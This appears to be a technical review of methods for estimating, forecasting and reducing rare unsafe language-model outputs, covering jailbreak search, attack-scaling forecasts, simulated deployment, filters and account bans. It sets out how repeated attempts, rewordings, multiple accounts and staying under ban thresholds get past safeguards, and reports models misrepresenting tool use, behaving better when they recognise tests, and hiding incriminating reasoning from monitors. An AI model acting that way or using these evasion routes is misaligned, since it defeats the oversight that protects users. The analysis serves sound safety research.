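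The comparison puts plain sampling at a disadvantage. Answers could be up to 128 tokens long, and the reported upper limits imply that the budget allowed only about 11 to 95 plain draws per test. More draws would have lowered the upper limit considerably, but finding an unsafe completion that occurs about once in 2.4 million draws would still have taken millions of draws.

The proof also requires that once the judge counts a partial answer as unsafe, it counts every continuation of that answer as unsafe too. The nitroglycerin tests met this condition with a keyword judge that flagged any answer containing "nitric acid", "sulfuric acid" or "acetic acid", since later text can't remove a word that has already appeared. But an answer can name an acid without giving usable instructions. With a judge that evaluates the whole answer, an opening that looks dangerous might lead to a harmless ending,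 and the total could then exceed p.

### Searching for one likely unsafe answer

In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) search the same tree for a single unsafe answer whose probability is above a threshold, which they call the *jailbreak oracle* problem. Their program, BOA, first draws ten ordinary completions. If none is unsafe, it explores the tree, favoring partial answers whose continuations a judge scores as more harmful. It stops when it finds an unsafe answer, completes the search without finding one, or times out after ten minutes.

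The researchers ran BOA on 128 harmful requests and eight open models. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found an unsafe answer while processing the same number of tokens.

| Model | Plain sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |

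BOA found more unsafe answers than plain sampling for every model, but part of its advantage could come from the judge's errors, since a search for high scores will also tend to find answers the judge wrongly marks as unsafe. Lin and colleagues based their judge on one that agreed well with humans, but they chose the model that runs it because it led to the most discoveries. A model that raised more false alarms would also have done well by that measure.

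The threshold applies to the probability of one exact answer relative to a typical answer of the same length, so it does not limit p. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 means that the answer must be at least one ten-thousandth as probable as the typical one. Lin and colleagues describe this as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but that does not follow. If a typical answer of some length has a probability of 10^-20, the threshold for an unsafe one is 10^-24, and nobody would ever see that exact answer by sampling. Conversely, a model could have a million unsafe answers, each with a probability of 10^-8. Its p would be 1% even if every one of those answers fell below the threshold.

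*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that finding one failure differs from estimating its probability. BOA finds failures, and its creators call it a falsification tool, meaning it can prove a model unsafe for a prompt but can't prove it safe.

Many of BOA's searches were also inconclusive. For Llama 3.1 8B, 69.5% timed out and 24.2% found an unsafe answer, so BOA completed its search and found nothing for only eight of the 128 requests. For the 70-billion-parameter version, 41.4% timed out and BOA completed its search for 58 requests.

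Even a completed search covers only the decoding settings used. Llama 3.1 8B uses top-p truncation by default. When Lin and colleagues switched to top-k sampling, BOA found unsafe answers for more than 90% of the requests, compared with 24.2% at the default settings.

### When a method finds nothing

The methods differ most in what a tester can conclude when no unsafe completion turns up.

| Method | What it provides | Access needed | Meaning of a null result |
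|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | An interval for p | Completions | p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | An unbiased estimate of p | Model weights | p may be tiny, or the proposal model may have missed the unsafe completions |
| Time-to-unsafe-sampling (Davidov and colleagues) | A lower bound on the wait, correct for about 90% of prompts | Completions for many prompts | The wait is longer than the number of draws made |
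| Sound bounds (Nazeri and colleagues) | A certain lower limit on p | Model weights | None, since a lower limit of zero is always true |
| Jailbreak oracle (Lin and colleagues) | One unsafe answer above a threshold | Token probabilities | No single answer is above the threshold if the search finished, and nothing if it timed out |

Of the five methods, only plain sampling can turn a null result into an upper limit on p for a particular prompt using just independent draws and a reliable judge. It is also the only one an outsider can use on a single prompt when a company provides only the model's answers. A developer with access to the weights can estimate much lower rates with importance sampling, but confirming by plain sampling that a rate is below one in a million would still take about 3 million draws, all of them safe.

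## Can risk at large N be forecast from a small test?

A tester who can draw only 100 completions per request may still want to forecast the risk at 10,000. The right method depends on why N is growing. If an attacker makes more attempts on the same requests, the tester needs to forecast ASR@N. If more people use the model, N counts new queries, most of which the tester has never seen. Forecasts of ASR@N have been accurate to within a few percentage points in tests that extended the number of attempts about tenfold. Forecasts for new queries are much rougher, because the risk may come from queries that the test set does not contain.

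### More attempts on the same requests

The obvious way to forecast risk at large N is to put each request's observed success rate into 1-(1-p)^N and average the results. This forecast tends to be too low, because a request with no successes in the test gets a forecast of zero at every N. For example, a request with a true p of 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no successes in a 100-attempt test, even though it has an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000 attempts.

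Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the requests as a group. Their method, SABER, has three steps.

1. Make n attempts on each request and count the successes.
2. Find the Beta distribution of rates that makes those counts most probable. If a request's rate comes from Beta(α, β), it has k successes in n attempts with probability C(n, k) B(k+α, n-k+β) / B(α, β). The fit picks the α and β that maximize the product of these probabilities over all requests.
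3. Extend the curve from the measured ASR@n. Since the unbroken share falls roughly as N^(-α) under a Beta distribution, the forecast is ASR@N = 1 - (1-ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and the fitted α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 - (1 - 0.6) × (100/1,000)^0.4, or 84%. In step 2, a request with no successes counts as evidence of a low rate, not of a zero rate. Another version of SABER computes the whole curve from α and β, without the measured point. Using the measured point usually worked better because it corrects part of the error when the rates don't exactly follow a Beta distribution.

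To test the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, for every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. They then forecast ASR@1,000 from a random 100 attempts per request. Over the 12 combinations, SABER's forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request forecast. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.)

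The table shows the six combinations that used the HarmBench classifier as judge. The text alterations come from Best-of-N Jailbreaking. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write text that makes other models comply, and Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model that rewrites requests.

| Attack and model | Measured ASR@1,000 | Request-by-request forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
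| ADV-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text alterations, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text alterations, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

SABER's errors are small, but nine of its 12 forecasts underestimated the risk and only two overestimated it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but cannot yet explain it. Measuring error in percentage points also makes forecasts near 100% look more accurate than they are. For Jailbreak-R1 against GPT-4.1-mini, SABER predicted that 0.29% of requests would remain unbroken, about ten times the measured 0.03%.

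The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The largest error, 6.05 points, came from one of the other three.

### When the weaker attack overtakes the stronger one

Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than the text alterations at one attempt. By 15 attempts the text alterations were ahead.

The fitted distributions explain the reversal. They imply an average success rate per attempt of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the text alterations, but α is only 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the alterations. ADV-LLM breaks some requests almost immediately and makes slow progress on the rest. At 15 attempts the fitted curves give 52% for ADV-LLM and 56% for the alterations, and by 1,000 attempts the measured gap is 17 points. A developer who tested each attack once would have worked on the wrong defense first. (At one point the paper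 states that a small α makes risk grow quickly with N. Its own formulas imply the opposite.)

The forecast can also run in reverse, to find how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate:

N = n × [(1-ASR@n) / (1-target)]^(1/α).

Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many attempts it would take to reach 95% in three cases. The estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. This was an easy test because all three targets were close to the 200 attempts already made.

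Estimates of how many attempts it takes to reach a distant target are very sensitive to α because the exponent is 1/α. In the earlier example, where 100 attempts break 60% of requests, reaching 95% takes about 18,000 attempts if α is 0.4 and about 102,000 if α is 0.3. The same change in α lowers the forecast for 1,000 attempts only from 84% to 80%.

### Bias in earlier fits

Kazdan and colleagues had already proposed nearly the same Beta fit in 2025, after finding a bias in the method that Schaeffer and colleagues used. That method converted each request's counts into an estimated rate, sorted the rates into bins and fitted a distribution to the bins. It put too much weight on very low rates, and its forecasts at large N were consistently too low.

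In a simulation, Kazdan and colleagues gave 64 imaginary problems success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, then forecast success at 1,000 attempts from 256 attempts in total. The typical error (root mean squared error) was about 17 percentage points with the binned fit and 0.4 points with a fit to the raw counts. This is an easy case for the newer method because an even spread of rates is a Beta distribution.

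They also criticize the common practice of drawing a straight line through success rates on logarithmic axes. The points have correlated errors, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also have a slow component that is too small to notice at first. Suppose the unbroken share after N attempts is 0.99/N + 0.01/N^0.1. Between 1 and 10 attempts it falls almost as fast as 1/N, and a line through those two points predicts an unbroken share of 0.12% at 1,000 attempts. The true share is 0.6%, about five times as high, because the slow component now makes up most of it.

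In their tests, the straight-line forecasts often exceeded 100%. But the regression they describe fits a power law to the success rate itself, whereas Best-of-N Jailbreaking fits one to -log(ASR@N), which can never give a success rate above 100%. The impossible forecasts are therefore not evidence against the Best-of-N Jailbreaking curve.

Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the test divides its attempts among requests. At each step, their program tries the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. It soon stops trying easy requests, so most attempts go to the hard ones, which determine the result at large N. The Beta fit allows this because it can handle a different number of attempts for each request.

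The benefit of concentrating attempts on hard problems is clearest when some problems are impossible. In one simulation, half the problems had a success rate of 30% and the other half a rate of zero, so overall success could never exceed 50%. With equal attempts on every problem, the forecast was too high because impossible problems looked the same as hard ones in the test. Concentrating on the hard problems brought the forecast close to 50% much sooner. On real data, the researchers could not isolate this strategy's contribution.

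The total number of attempts may matter more than how a tester divides them among requests. With about 8,000 attempts, SABER's mean error was 2.15 points for 159 requests tried 50 times each and 2.27 points for 40 requests tried 200 times each. With about 800 attempts, the error was between 3.0 and 3.5 points for every split that Feng and colleagues tried.

Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts of mathematics, programming and jailbreaking results against 10,000 real attempts per problem. Their method was the most accurate overall, but 10,000 attempts is too few to measure rates below about one in 10,000, and they note that frontier developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. The choice of curve matters more at that scale, and it already made a difference at up to 10,000 attempts, where Biroli's log-normal model outperformed the Beta distribution.

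### More queries from more people

If each new query is sampled once, the formula depends only on the average rate over all queries, but a few rare queries can dominate that average. Suppose one query in 10,000 has a 10% rate of unsafe completions and all the others have a rate of one in a million. The average is about 1.1 in 100,000, and 100,000 queries have a 67% chance of producing at least one unsafe completion. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of the risky ones. If it includes none, even perfect measurements of every tested query's rate would give an average of one in a million and a forecast of about 10% for the same 100,000 queries.

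*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest queries in a test to forecast how risky the riskiest queries in a much larger set will be. The method has five steps.

1. Measure the rate p of each test query.
2. Convert each rate into a score, -log(-log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, record the share of test queries that score at least as high. The top score among 1,000 queries has a share of 1 in 1,000.
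4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share as a function of the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n and convert the score there back into a rate. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line in step 4 is straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with how a model's error falls during training, so the straight line is an assumption that needs testing.

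The line means that log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have rates above 10^-8 and the top 0.1% have rates above 10^-6. The exponent shrinks from -8 to -6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is 10^-4.5, or about 1 in 32,000. The forecast is about 1 in 2,400 for 100,000 queries and about 1 in 340 for a million.

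### How accurate the query forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries seeking harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 test queries per forecast to predict the worst-query risk, meaning the highest rate among n queries, for n between 10,000 and 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

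The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. (In that curve, the logarithm of -log p is normally distributed, whereas in Biroli's the logarithm of p is.) Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but they can still mislead a developer about which problems to fix.

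The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal curve. This is hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten, because if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one unsafe completion when each of up to 500,000 queries is sampled once. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of more than 300. The probability of at least one unsafe completion could be high even when no single query had a high rate of them.

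To save computation, most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation per query, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. An answer that gave the same information in different words did not count. The results are therefore better evidence about whether such forecasts can work than about how often these models give dangerous answers.

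In a smaller experiment that tested the question more directly, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where success was rare, and searched them for a keyword. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. However, 500 answers are too few to measure a rate below 0.2%, so the forecasts covered a much narrower range of rates, which limited how large the errors could be.

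### The same request in different words

Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change a rate by orders of magnitude, so rates measured on a fixed list of requests may poorly predict the rates for what users will type. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated rate of about 1 in 8 million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". For Phi-4, another rewording raised the rate from about one in a million to 19%.

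SABER's forecasts for a benchmark therefore apply to the benchmark's wording and the attack tested. Sampling the original xenophobia request millions more times would reveal almost nothing about the reworded one.

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from unseen wordings with a simple method. Let s be the share of test queries whose rate exceeds some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

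1 - (1-s)^n.

This is the same formula as before, but a "success" is now a dangerous query instead of an unsafe completion. If 2% of test queries exceed the threshold, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too.

The researchers pooled their 7,725 reworded prompts, used 30% as the test and treated the rest as new queries. The forecasts matched the results well for several thresholds. But if they split the prompts at random, as their description suggests, almost every new query was a rewording of a request already in the test. The new set was also only a little over twice as large as the test. If no test query exceeds the threshold, s and the forecast are both zero, a problem the Gumbel line is meant to solve.

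The two approaches could be combined. Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence because sampling took a lot of compute, and importance sampling could estimate the actual rates of harmful answers with less.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

Developers also need to forecast how a model will behave with ordinary users before they release it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count each kind of misbehavior, and the share of replies that show it is the forecast. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model.

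OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tools. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release. The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Its forecasts were closer to the real rates in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8.

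Across the releases, the simulation was also good at predicting the direction of large changes. In categories where OpenAI could compare it with the usual test, which uses prompts that previously led models to misbehave, the simulation was right 92% of the time. The usual test was right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

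Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to the simulation's failure to reproduce the conditions in which the model runs, such as its tools. When they had GPT-5.4 reply again to its own users' messages, the rates still differed from those in real use, so changes in what users asked could not be the cause. Without the simulation problem, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

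A forecast can also fail if a model recognizes a test and behaves better than usual. Building tests from old conversations seems to reduce this risk. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all the examples from traditional tests.

### Agents and outside testers

Agent runs are harder to simulate because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls while files and websites change. Letting a new model repeat those actions on live systems could also do damage. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools, using the original files and records of earlier calls. When the imitating model had these materials, a model classifying runs as simulated or real did no better than chance.

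OpenAI has since used the approach on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Some of OpenAI's checks rely on that reasoning, so part of the drop could be due to misbehavior becoming harder to detect.

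Outside testers cannot access private conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Older public conversations may not include the kinds of request that cause problems for current models.

### When forecasts fail

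All these methods assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Kazdan and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who learn from failures. Even ordinary use changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that.

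A forecast is also no longer reliable when the model, attack or judge changes. In SABER's tests with GPT-4.1-mini and the HarmBench classifier, α ranged from 0.16 to 0.99 depending on the attack. Switching to the other judge lowered the highest of these values to 0.72. A developer who updates a model has to repeat the measurements, since the old curve may have the wrong starting point and slope.

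The hardest failures to anticipate come from parts of the tail that the test never reached. The Gumbel method works only if risk rises smoothly from the riskiest test queries to the rarest queries in real use. In the earlier example, one query in 10,000 has a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of one in a million. If the test misses the risky queries, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line through them cannot predict the jump to 10%. A newly discovered jailbreak that a few users share could have the same effect.

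Simulated deployment has a similar limit. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing it, yet a billion real conversations would produce about 100 failures. Without an assumption about the shape of the tail, if a million replies contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million for the failure rate, which would allow about 3,000 failures in a billion replies.

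## What does the argument imply for safeguards?

A developer can reduce the chance of at least one unsafe completion by lowering p, filtering the model's outputs, or limiting how many draws one person can make. When N is large, a safeguard's failure rate on a single draw is a poor guide to its value. Whether each retry gives an attacker a new chance to get past the safeguard matters more.

### What a lower rate buys

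Lowering p from 0.01% to 0.001% raises the number of draws an attacker needs for a 50% chance of an unsafe completion from about 6,900 to about 69,000. That would stop most people who type their requests by hand, but a script can make the extra draws overnight.

Even a large cut in the rate of unsafe completions per attempt can have a modest effect on the share of requests broken. If every request's rate falls tenfold, N attempts per request break about as many requests as N/10 did before. In Best-of-N Jailbreaking, 10,000 attempts per request broke 78% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Based on a power law through the paper's published results, a tenfold cut in every rate would have lowered that share only to about 62%.

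Some recent cuts are larger than tenfold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on prompts that attacking models wrote to jailbreak earlier OpenAI models. For severe biological requests, the share of attacks that got unsafe help fell from 89.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.8% with Astra, a factor of 50. For cybersecurity requests, it fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 5. The comparison favors Astra because the prompts target older models' weaknesses. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

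In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, the failure rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attempt had that lower average rate, the chance of at least one success would still be 19% over 100 attempts and 88% over 1,000. The true figures are probably lower, since rates differ between scenarios.

### Why training seldom meets the rarest answers

Much safety training uses reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only if the model produces that answer during training.

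If p = 0.001% and training draws 64 completions per prompt, the chance that at least one completion for a given prompt is unsafe is 0.064%. With 20,000 such prompts, training would produce about 13 unsafe completions among 1.28 million, so for nearly all the prompts the model would have to generalize from its mistakes on others. An attacker who draws 100,000 completions for one of those prompts, rather than 64, has a 63% chance of getting at least one that is unsafe.

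Training also lowers p more slowly as p falls. In a simplified model with one safe and one unsafe answer, plain gradient training lowers p at a rate proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the unsafe answer appears with probability p. The other comes from the softmax, where a given change in a token's score changes a small probability less than a large one. 1/p therefore grows at a constant rate, so each tenfold cut in p takes ten times as much training as the one before.

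Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the bad answers. The second model aims to produce each answer with a probability proportional to

(probability under the main model) × exp(-β × reward),

where a larger β puts more weight on the worst answers. Training then lowers the main model's probability of what the second model finds, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps up the average quality. The idea resembles the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues use to measure rare answers, but here the less safe model supplies training material.

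In a toy experiment, a small model continued the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

The researchers also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the share of bad answers, even when it made half as many updates to the main model to offset its extra sampling. It also seemed to make the models more resistant to an attack that counted as successful if any of 1,000 sampled answers was bad, though that test used only ten prompts.

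These results provide little evidence about rates as low as 0.001%. The main test of the larger model drew 10,000 answers from each trained copy, too few to measure a rate far below 0.01%. The same reward model was used to guide training and to classify answers as bad, so the test could not reveal harm that the reward model misses. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to a model that is already well trained, because the second model would find few bad answers to learn from. They also warn that somebody could steal the second model, which is deliberately harmful.

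The more common remedy is adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause failures and adds them to the training data. OpenAI used it for Astra, with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. A model learns much more easily from a prompt on which it fails often than from one on which it fails once in 100,000 draws. But *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. The paper proposes estimating the probability of a rare output and training the model to minimize that estimate, which would not require finding an example first. In 2024, the estimation alone was difficult on small models.

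### Fixed and resampled filters

Suppose p is 1% and a filter catches 99% of unsafe completions. Then 0.01% of all completions are unsafe and reach the user, but the risk over many draws depends on whether the filter misses at random or always on the same requests.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen request yields at least one unsafe completion that gets past the filter.

| Draws | Filter misses at random on each draw | Filter always misses on the same 1% of requests |
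|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1.0% |

Both filters have the same expected number of unsafe completions at every N, and a test with one draw per request could not distinguish them.

Real filters fall between the two. A deterministic filter that checks only the request gives the same verdict each time the request is repeated. A filter that checks the answer gets new text on each draw, so its misses can vary even if it is deterministic. A language-model judge that samples its verdict adds a further chance of error on each retry. A developer can avoid this by storing the verdict and reusing it for identical text.

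The 1% ceiling also applies only to someone who repeats the same words. If each rewording has an independent 1% chance of getting past a fixed filter, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 rewordings will. A fixed filter therefore works best when its decisions depend on what the user is requesting rather than how they phrase it.

Adding a second filter helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 1% of requests and either one can block an answer, only about 0.01% of requests get past both. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Ideally, the two filters' errors would be unrelated, but each filter would make the same errors on every retry, so that repeating a blocked request wouldn't help.

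Some pairs of checks do not multiply protection in this way. Part of OpenAI's system runs a fast classifier on every conversation and passes suspicious content to a slower model, which decides whether to block it. An unsafe answer gets through if either stage misses it, so if each stage had a 1% miss rate, the combined rate would be about 2%. This design saves computation because the slower model runs on only a fraction of the traffic.

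Real miss rates can be far above 1%. The Astra card reports a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, in which Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%.

### Stopping an answer early

A filter can also act before the answer is finished. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each of an answer's first few steps to estimate the chance that the full answer will be unsafe. The training target for each partial answer was the share of 16 sampled continuations that a judge labelled unsafe.

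ProbGuard was tested on Qwen3-8B with six jailbreak methods and 200 harmful requests, or 1,200 attacks in all. Without a defense, 550 attacks succeeded. With ProbGuard checking the first ten tokens, nine succeeded (0.75%), compared with 29 (2.42%) for the best existing filter tested. These results do not measure how often ProbGuard stops harmless answers.

The results also don't show what happens when an attack is retried. If each attempt had an independent 0.75% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 53%. If the nine successes came from requests on which ProbGuard always fails, retrying would barely raise the success rate above 0.75%.

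ProbGuard's design suits unsafe answers that show signs of harm early. If a partial answer has a 0.1% chance of turning unsafe, all 16 of its sampled continuations will be safe 98% of the time, and the training target will then be zero. ProbGuard therefore learns to recognize openings that often lead to harm, such as a sentence that agrees to help. It would usually miss an answer that starts as a refusal and turns unsafe after the tenth token. Checking again later in the answer would catch some of these cases.

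### Regenerating until several checkers approve

Some systems replace a rejected answer with a new one. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have n copies of a checking model vote on each answer. If at least k approve, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the model that wrote the answer writes another, and the copies vote again.

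Let b be the share of generated answers that are bad, and a the chance that a checker approves a bad answer. If the checkers err independently, a bad answer gets at least k votes with probability

P_bad = sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) a^i (1-a)^(n-i).

P_good is the same sum with the approval rate for good answers. The share of accepted answers that are bad is then

b P_bad / [b P_bad + (1-b) P_good].

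In one test, Watts and Sokol told a customer service bot not to reveal a password and sent it a prompt that extracted the password in 11 of 50 tries (22%). Checkers approved 18.4% of the bad answers and 95.3% of the good ones. With six checkers, the formula predicted that 2.2% of accepted answers would reveal the password, and the measured figure was 3.2%. In a second test, a user pressed the model to accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Checking cut the failure rate from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions match its formula only with three.)

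The password result fits the formula less well than it seems. The bot produced 168 bad answers during the test, and 32 of them (19%) got past the checkers, whereas the formula predicts 8%. The final failure rate was close to the prediction partly because the bot revealed the password less often than before.

A likely reason is that the checkers' errors are not independent. They all read the same answer, and some bad answers are more convincing than others. If 1% of the bad answers in the password test could fool every checker, at least 0.3% of accepted answers would be bad however many checkers voted. Adding checkers removes the randomness in the verdict on each answer, so a large panel behaves almost like a fixed filter that accepts the same bad answers every time.

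Watts and Sokol allow for this in a more cautious estimate that gives each sampled answer its own approval rate. They prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with cost as long as some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one, but acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when there are so many possible answers. For the password task, the cautious estimate implies a failure rate of one in a trillion at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer. But the estimate uses only 11 bad answers, and a sample that small could easily miss a type that makes up a fifth of all bad answers.

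Regeneration can also make unsafe answers more likely. If the checkers reject refusals as unhelpful, the system keeps sampling until it gets something else, as an attacker would. Suppose 0.01% of answers are unsafe and the rest are refusals, and the checkers accept half of the unsafe answers but only 1% of the refusals. About 0.5% of accepted answers will then be unsafe, 50 times the original rate.

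### A race between success and detection

A developer who notices repeated attempts can end them. Let d be the chance that an attempt leads the developer to close the account, and assume that no attempt both succeeds and triggers detection. The probability S that success comes first satisfies

S = p + (1-p-d)S,

because an attempt that does neither leaves the attacker where they started. Solving gives S = p/(p+d).

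If each attempt has a p = 0.01% chance of success and a d = 1% chance of detection that stops the attacker, the attacker succeeds before being detected about 1% of the time. Although this detector misses 99% of attempts, it protects better against a persistent attacker than a filter that catches a random 99% of unsafe completions but lets the attacker continue, because unlimited attempts are certain to get past the filter eventually.

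The protection lasts only while the attacker stays banned. If they can open new accounts, each one has the same 1% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success over M accounts is 1-(1-S)^M. This reaches 50% at 70 accounts and 95% at about 300. At roughly 99 attempts per account, 70 accounts allow about 6,900 attempts, the same number needed for a 50% chance without detection. Bans therefore force the attacker to keep opening accounts but don't change how many attempts they need.

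An attacker may also know the threshold for a ban and stay below it. If a developer bans an account only after ten suspicious requests, someone who makes nine from each account will never trigger a ban. Linking accounts that belong to the same person is therefore as important as spotting the requests.

Detection is much more effective when the attacker needs several unsafe completions. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection, the attacker gets one success before being detected half the time, but ten successes only 0.1% of the time. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. It is less worried about a single response getting past one layer of defense, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. The calculation holds only if each success is as hard as the last. A jailbreak that works on any request makes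 later successes easier, since the attacker has to find it only once.

### What developers do about repeated attempts

OpenAI's measures affect p as well as N. When an account reaches a risk threshold, the company may monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced biological or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a setting for accounts the company considers higher-risk, in which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. Someone whose early attempts look suspicious may therefore have a lower p on later ones.

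When an organization that builds on OpenAI's models repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI first warns it with an error and an email, according to *Safety checks*, a guide for developers. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to GPT-5. In seven days, a script making one attempt a second could make about 600,000 attempts if nothing else blocked it. OpenAI can also block an individual user's identifier when it is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, but the guide warns businesses to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

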